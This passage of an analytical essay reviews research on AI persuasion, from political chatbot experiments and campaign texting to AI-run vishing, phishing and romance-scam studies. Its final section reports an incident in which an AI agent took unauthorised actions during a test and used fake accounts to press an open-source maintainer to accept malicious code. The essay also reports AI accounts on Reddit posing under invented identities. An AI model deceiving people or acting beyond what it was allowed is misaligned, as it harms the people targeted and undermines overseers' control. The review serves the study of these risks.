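Other research suggests that knowing about a persuader's motive gives limited protection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose a book with the help of an AI shopping assistant and then decide whether to keep it or take cash. When the assistant merely listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it actively promoted them, 55.5% did, even though the books were labelled "Sponsored" and participants had been told that some products would be promoted. When the assistant was instructed to hide its intent, the share was lower, at 40.7%, perhaps because it had to promote the books less openly.

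### Paid to read and reply

These participants gave their own opinions, signed with their own names and chose books they could keep. Because none of them was playing a part, the studies avoid a central weakness of the AI-box games.

However, the studies also resemble those games in that people have committed to the conversation. A gatekeeper has to keep listening, and the persuasion studies pay participants to do much the same. Hackenburg's participants earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. Schoenegger's quiz takers had to stay on each question for at least two minutes and were supposed to send at least two messages. In ordinary life, people can delete an unwanted political message after reading a few words.

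Participants also read an unusual amount. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that in a typical conversation the participant typed 68 words and the chatbot typed 614. If the AI persuades by supplying many claims, its advantage depends on people reading through them.

### Whether participants were being obliging

People who spend 15 minutes with an AI that argues for one side can guess what the researchers are studying, and they might report a change of mind to be helpful. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested this possibility by repeating five kinds of survey experiment with more than 12,000 participants and telling some of them what the researchers expected. This information did not change the results. Even offering participants money to answer as the researchers hoped did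 not consistently increase the effects.

Woodley and colleagues' online experiments also suggest that demand effects above 0.2 standard deviations are unlikely. If ratings in Hackenburg's experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points, a demand effect of that size would be five points, whereas the AI's effect was about 13. Demand effects of this size could therefore exaggerate the result but not produce all of it.

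These reassuring results may not carry over to conversations. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses the possibility that survey participants don't oblige the researcher because they barely notice what she wants. People who have to read and answer an AI are paying more attention, so they have a better chance of working out what the study is about.

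Asking the same question before and after the conversation may also reveal the study's purpose to participants. An often-cited study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that this design did little harm, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that their conclusion is based on six experiments with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

Participants' wish to be helpful is less likely to distort the comparison between AI and human persuaders. Both argued for the same proposals, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had, so the wish should have affected both groups. It could still favour the AI if its long, fact-filled messages made the study's purpose more obvious. The comparison with the control group is weaker, because people who had chatted about a neutral topic had not been given a position to agree with.

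Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a small part of the AI's effect lasted for months, which is hard to explain as momentary politeness. This argument doesn't apply to the larger part that disappeared, which could have been either real persuasion that wore off or polite answers that people had no reason to repeat.

Researchers could test this with a method proposed in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017), which presses some participants to answer one way and others the opposite way. If the pressure is at least as strong as any in the original study, the answer people would give without pressure should lie between the two results. In studies of AI conversations, this would show how much of a 13-point shift could come from participants trying to help the researchers.

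### Campaigns and nudges outside studies

Persuasion appears less effective in election campaigns. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on how campaign contact and advertising affect Americans' choice of candidate. The average effect in general elections was zero. They then ran nine more experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

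Campaigns can sometimes persuade voters even when the average effect is zero. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), by the same researchers, describes how Working America ran early experiments to find groups of voters open to persuasion. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polls, experience and intuition.

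Ordinary campaign material appears much more persuasive in surveys than in field experiments. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a 30- to 60-second campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees charged to state residents. Support for the policy rose by 13.5 percentage points after the video, compared with 20.3 after a conversation with an AI. Since even a short video can appear to have such a large effect, a large effect in this kind of survey is poor evidence of a large effect in an election. The comparison with field experiments isn't exact, because they measured support for candidates, while the survey measured support for a policy immediately afterwards.

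Government programmes show a similar gap. A nudge is a small change in how officials present a choice, such as a clearer letter or a timely reminder. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American "nudge units". The published nudges increased the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the units' nudges.

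### Why the effects shrink

Attention, competing messages, fading and selective publication could each produce such gaps, and they have different implications for AI.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap in nudge effects to journals favouring successful results, a problem made worse by small trials, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. Such selection is less of a concern for the main AI experiments, which were large and followed plans registered beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues also reported results that made the AI look weaker, including that it tied with the debaters and that its effect on donations later disappeared.

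A follow-up in September 2026 received answers from 2,782 participants in the attitude experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

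The effect of campaign advertising also seems to fade. According to Mother Jones, Kalla and Broockman found a promising effect from advertising a few months before an election, but it wore off by Election Day. Fading matters less to a persuader who needs someone to act only once and can choose when, such as an AI trying to talk a guard into opening a door.

The effect of competing messages is harder to isolate. In an experiment, the AI argues without an opponent, whereas voters hear from both sides and from their friends. A study published in Nature offers some evidence, because its chatbots argued for candidates during real election campaigns. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that in the United States a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters by nearly four points out of 100 when it talked about policy, and a pro-Trump one moved Harris supporters by 2.3. Those shifts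 are much smaller than Hackenburg's 13-point shift on policy proposals.

The election study found larger effects outside the United States. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) reported in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about one in ten voters in Canada and Poland switched to supporting the AI's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Americans had probably already heard more about Trump and Harris than any chatbot could add in a typical six-minute conversation, which could explain the smaller effect. But strong party loyalty could also explain it, and Hackenburg's participants talked for more than twice as long. The figures are consistent with competing messages weakening persuasion, but they don't show by how much.

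Lack of attention may be the largest obstacle to persuading the public, but it matters less for some people, such as an employee whose job is to read what an AI writes. Like the participants in these studies, she is paid to read and reply, so she can't ignore the AI's messages as a voter can. The near-zero effects of campaigns are therefore a poor guide to how she would respond. Unlike the participants, however, she also has duties, colleagues and more time to become wary.

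### AI text messages to voters

American campaigns have begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters, and their response rates give some idea of how often people reply when they aren't paid to. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, or 1.7%, according to CBS News. The political firm Vector reported over 35,000 conversations from more than three million texts, or about 1.2%.

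Companies that sell these services sometimes give higher figures. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a partner at Vector says that 5% to 10% of people respond. But he reports 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, a rate of about 1%. Many of the other responses may be one-word replies or requests to stop.

The same partner told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who do reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. The partner also described a woman who told the AI about coming to terms with her parents' racism, even though it had told her at the start that it was a digital assistant. She wrote that she had never shared this with anyone. This is a single story from someone selling the product, but it suggests that people can keep talking to a machine for reasons other than payment.

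Low reply rates greatly reduce the average effect. If 1.2% of recipients have a conversation that moves them by 13 points, the average shift among everyone who got a text is

0.012 × 13 ≈ 0.16 points.

In the spring of 2026, a group supporting Chris Taylor, a candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that over 10,000 responded. If each response led to a conversation as persuasive as those in the Nature study, between one in 25 and one in ten of those who responded would have switched to Taylor. That would be 400 to 1,000 votes, or less than 0.1% of the people texted.

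Taylor won easily, but that doesn't show whether the texts worked. Nobody has reported comparing recipients with similar voters who got no text, and an effect this small would be hard to detect even in a randomised trial on the whole list. The people who replied may also have differed from the paid participants in the Nature study. Some probably wanted information about a candidate they hardly knew, which could make them easier to persuade, while others may have replied only to complain. These campaigns are good evidence of how many people will talk to a political AI, but they don't measure how many change their vote.

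### The Reddit experiment

A team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a symbol called a delta to anyone whose reply changes their mind.

According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system excluded posts that required recent knowledge and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of reply. Some replies used only the text of the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had guessed from the poster's earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge chose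 the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment before it went online.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI using personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI using only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personal details made no detectable difference. The gap between the AI and human users is large, but the experiment did not randomly assign posts to a human or an AI. The human figure covers all direct replies to posts, including hasty ones, and these replies, unlike the AI's, were not chosen as the best of 16 drafts. A fairer comparison is with experienced users who had earned at least 30 deltas. The AI did better than about 96% of them when it used only the post, and about 98% when it used personal details.

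The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that users or moderators later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were of equal size, the AI earned about 70 deltas on the remaining posts. Even if it had failed on every deleted post, its success rate would have been about 6.6%, still more than twice the human figure. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, but those comments probably include follow-up replies, so the rate isn't directly comparable.

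Another difficulty is that the AI used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that it posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Invented experience, rather than argument, may have persuaded some posters. A human commenter could have had the same advantage only by lying too.

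The posters were not paid and had no researcher to please, so the experiment avoids both of the main objections to the survey studies. But they had come to a forum meant for changing people's minds, where awarding a delta is polite and takes no effort. Their behaviour is reasonable evidence that an AI can win arguments with people who invite them, but much weaker evidence about people who don't. It also does not show whether the posters still held their new opinions a week later or acted on them.

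The experiment caused an outcry because the researchers had not asked the forum's users for consent. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers will not publish the results, so the short summary has not had the scrutiny of a published paper. The university also said that its ethics committee would coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them. That would treat users more fairly, but users who expect AI accounts may argue with strangers differently, and researchers would again be studying people who know they might be in a test.

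## Scams and social pressure by AI systems

A scammer lies to get something the target ought to keep, such as a password or savings, whereas a Reddit user who changes his mind in an argument loses nothing. Researchers can't ethically run a real scam, so every study of AI-run deception leaves out part of what happens in a real one. Some use invented secrets, and others stop at a click or a harmless favour. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) only asked participants to judge how suspicious AI-written phishing emails looked, which can't show who would have clicked. It didn't test the emails on their intended targets because doing so raises ethical concerns.

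### Guarding an invented secret

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an AI system that telephones people and tries to talk them into revealing information. They tested it on 240 people from Prolific who had opted in to studies that might deceive them. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company, was given a page of facts about the company, and took three calls. Two of the callers had honest purposes. The third tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, or the secretary's password or social security number, all of which were made up. Participants did not know that the callers were machines or that one of them was dishonest.

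Across four groups of 60, each given a stronger warning than the last, 124 people (52%) gave the secret away. The numbers of successful calls in the table are calculated from the researchers' breakdown of the failures.

| Warning | Phone number | Social security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
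| The same, with examples of what to protect | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Stronger reminder, and news of earlier phone attacks on the company | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

These rates are dated. The system ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced, and it paused awkwardly and sometimes interrupted people. The study had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI did better or worse than a person would have.

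The 77% mostly measures how people imagined a secretary's job, because the first group was told to be professional and help callers, but not that any of the information was secret. The third group's result is harder to dismiss. More than a third of them disclosed a phone number, social security number or password, even though their instructions named these as things to protect.

But they were still protecting someone who did not exist, like the role-players who typed in a doctor's password in the bank login experiment. A real secretary has a strong reason to guard her own social security number, which a thief could use to borrow money in her name. The players' number was invented, and half of them gave it up, compared with 44% for the password and 61% for the chief executive's phone number. One participant who gave out the chief executive's invented number wrote afterwards that staff at the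 IT company where they worked never give out the chief executive's direct number.

The game also removed some of the ways people protect themselves. Of the 116 participants who kept the secret, 48 had put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email. At a real company, that could have led someone to check the story, but in the game there was no colleague and the system hung up. The researchers also rejected 20 people who let the call go to an answering machine, which is a good defence against a real scammer. Counting them as refusals would lower the disclosure rate from 52% to 48%.

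The warnings probably reduced disclosure, although the researchers ran the four groups one after another instead of assigning people at random. Some participants in the later groups also refused to give honest callers public information, so the warnings may have made them warier of everyone without making them better at recognising fraud.

Longer calls succeeded less often, and Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that this is because people had more time to notice the deception. However, a call can end once the deception has worked, so success would shorten calls even if extra time made nobody more suspicious.

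### Phishing emails to real inboxes

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 people at their own addresses. They recruited participants on and around university campuses by offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants agreed to receive marketing emails tailored to their field of work, but the researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be recorded.

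Researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 25. In the control group, which received an ordinary scam email with a little personal detail, 12% clicked on the link. Human experts wrote an invitation to join a research project, and 54% of its recipients clicked. The rate was also 54% when an AI system looked up each person online and wrote them an individual email, and 56% when a human could correct the AI's work.

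With groups this small, the tie between the AI and the experts is weak evidence that they were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 27 percentage points in the AI's favour to 27 in the experts'. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier test on 112 people, in which emails written by GPT-4 alone had click rates of 30% to 44%, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method. AI may have caught up in the year between the tests, but the emails and participants also changed.

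The 54% click rate is well above the highest rate in the workplace trials, where 31% clicked on a notice about vacation policy. One reason may be that the offer appealed to students looking for a research project, and one participant said they were applying for similar programmes. People who had signed up for tailored emails may also have assumed that this was one of them. The researchers recorded only clicks, not whether anyone would have entered a password.

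Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity after signing up, and the researchers suggest that the click rate could be higher among people who read their email. That seems likely, but the rate can't be calculated from those 60. The researchers counted people as active if they claimed their reward within a week or clicked the link, so everyone who clicked was counted, while someone who read the email and ignored it might not have been.

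The later test, on older adults, produced a much lower figure. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 volunteers through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had consented to "a behavioral study on emails", and each received one to three AI-written phishing emails. Twelve clicked a link (11%, 95% confidence interval about 6% to 19%). Heiding and Lermen call these people "compromised", but the link only took them to a page explaining the study.

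The 11% result among older adults doesn't show that they are harder to fool than students. The AI in the student study had researched each recipient, whereas an example email from the later study is a short note offering free coffee at a charity event, personalized only with the recipient's name. The 11% is close to the 12% of students who clicked on the ordinary scam email. The later study also can't show whether using AI made a difference, because none of the older adults received an email written by a person.

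Heiding and Lermen think 11% is probably too low, because people who know they are in an email study and receive several odd emails within days may become cautious. This is plausible, and would be a larger problem here than in workplace trials, where employees do not know when a test is coming.

### A favour after a week of conversation

In a romance scam, the scammer spends weeks or months becoming the target's friend or lover before suggesting an investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated the friendly stage. Twenty-two people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They had agreed to a study of how people form relationships online and believed that both partners were human, but one was an AI system instructed to deny being an AI.

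On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten people (46%) to do so, and the human partners persuaded four (18%).

The p-value of 0.007 that the abstract gives just before these figures is for a questionnaire on which participants said they trusted the AI more. The evidence on the app is weaker. Because the same people dealt with both partners, its strength depends on how many installed the app for both. If all four who installed it for the human also did so for the AI, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If only three did, the p-value is 0.07, and if none did, it is 0.18.

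The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, and may have been less skilled than scammers who work for criminal gangs. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so it had more opportunity to win their trust. In the political persuasion experiments, the AI lost its lead over debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Nobody has tested whether the same would happen in a week of friendly conversation.

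Another ten people withdrew after starting the study. Gressel and colleagues say the ten left because of the time commitment or a lack of interest, not because of any harm. But someone who loses interest in a stranger's messages would also escape a real scam. If these ten had stayed and refused both requests, the rates would have been 31% for the AI and 13% for the human partners.

Participants were more personally involved than the invented company's secretaries. They talked about their own lives, and some became attached to the AI. One wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." But they had met the AI through a university study, which gave them reason to think a recommended app would be safe, much as Milgram's participants may have trusted Yale. Installing an app is also a small favour, and Gressel and colleagues accept that their rates don't predict how many people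 would hand over money.

Some participants had briefly suspected the AI but accepted its denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Guessing would almost never produce such a score, so most participants must have noticed some difference between their partners, even if they didn't see its significance until they knew one was an AI. Similarly, people in the phishing experiment recognised fake emails better when they knew what the study was about.

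Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT daily, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described an AI running a whole scam. The gangs had senior staff make the request for money, so the AI in the experiment carried out a step that real scammers did not yet trust AI with.

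### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive people who had not agreed to take part in any study. It did so during a cybersecurity challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

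In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a publicly used open-source program. The maintainers of such a program decide which changes to accept from strangers. The agent created several false identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but had not told it to avoid deception either.

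NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that the maintainer had help from a student in Texas, who was looking for projects to add to his CV when he noticed the malicious code and posted a public warning. Two accounts, which he took for people, then insisted that he was wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes one of the agent's replies: "I don't think your warning is fair." Bohns describes this kind of social pressure, though the student did not have to face anyone in person.

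One refusal is not enough to estimate how often people would refuse. An agent that could persuade nine in ten maintainers would still fail with the first one it tried 10% of the time. The 19 actions cannot be used as the number of attempts, because they include actions such as leaving messages for other AI agents. AISI thinks the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

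The case is more informative about the conditions that made refusal easier. Maintainers are expected to examine strangers' code, so doing so accuses nobody and takes no special courage. The code can reveal a problem even when its author seems honest. Because the discussion was public, an outsider who had not heard the agent's story first could join in. The assistant manager in the restaurant hoax had no such outsider in the office. In AISI's tests, it also helped that a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

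The student and the maintainer faced a real threat to a real program, but AISI can't yet say how far the agent treated the situation as fictional. It is also unclear how often agents would do this elsewhere, because AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions have.

### What fraud losses leave out

Official fraud figures cover people who had real money to lose. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. The more than 147,000 victims lost an average of about $33,000 each. The figures don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

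They also can't show how often people refuse. The number of reported victims depends on three quantities:

reported victims = attempts × share who give in × share of those who report it.

Roughly 80 million Americans are in this age group. If everyone who gave in reported it and one attempt in 100 succeeded, scammers made about 15 million attempts on the group in the year, or less than one for every five people. If one in 10,000 succeeded, they made about 1.5 billion, or about 18 per person. The higher figure is plausible given how common scam emails are, but the loss total is consistent with both.

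Losses can therefore be large even when almost everyone refuses, especially if attempts are cheap. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that a call from their system cost $0.39. A scammer who succeeded once in 1,000 calls would pay about $390 for each success, a small fraction of the average loss in the FBI figures.

A rise in losses is just as hard to interpret. Heiding and Lermen also cite US Federal Trade Commission data showing that older people's reports of high-loss impersonation scams more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. People may have become easier to fool, or scammers may have become more convincing. Scammers may also have contacted more people or asked for larger sums, and victims may have become more willing to report scams.

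Romance scammers also choose whom to ask for money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that operators drop targets who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Scammers therefore never ask many of the people who would refuse. Even with a complete record of requests and payments, the share of people who paid when asked would overstate how readily the people scammers first contacted give in.

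Totals of money lost also leave out some people who complied with a scam. An 85-year-old retired doctor, one of the older adults who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, told the researchers that he had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.
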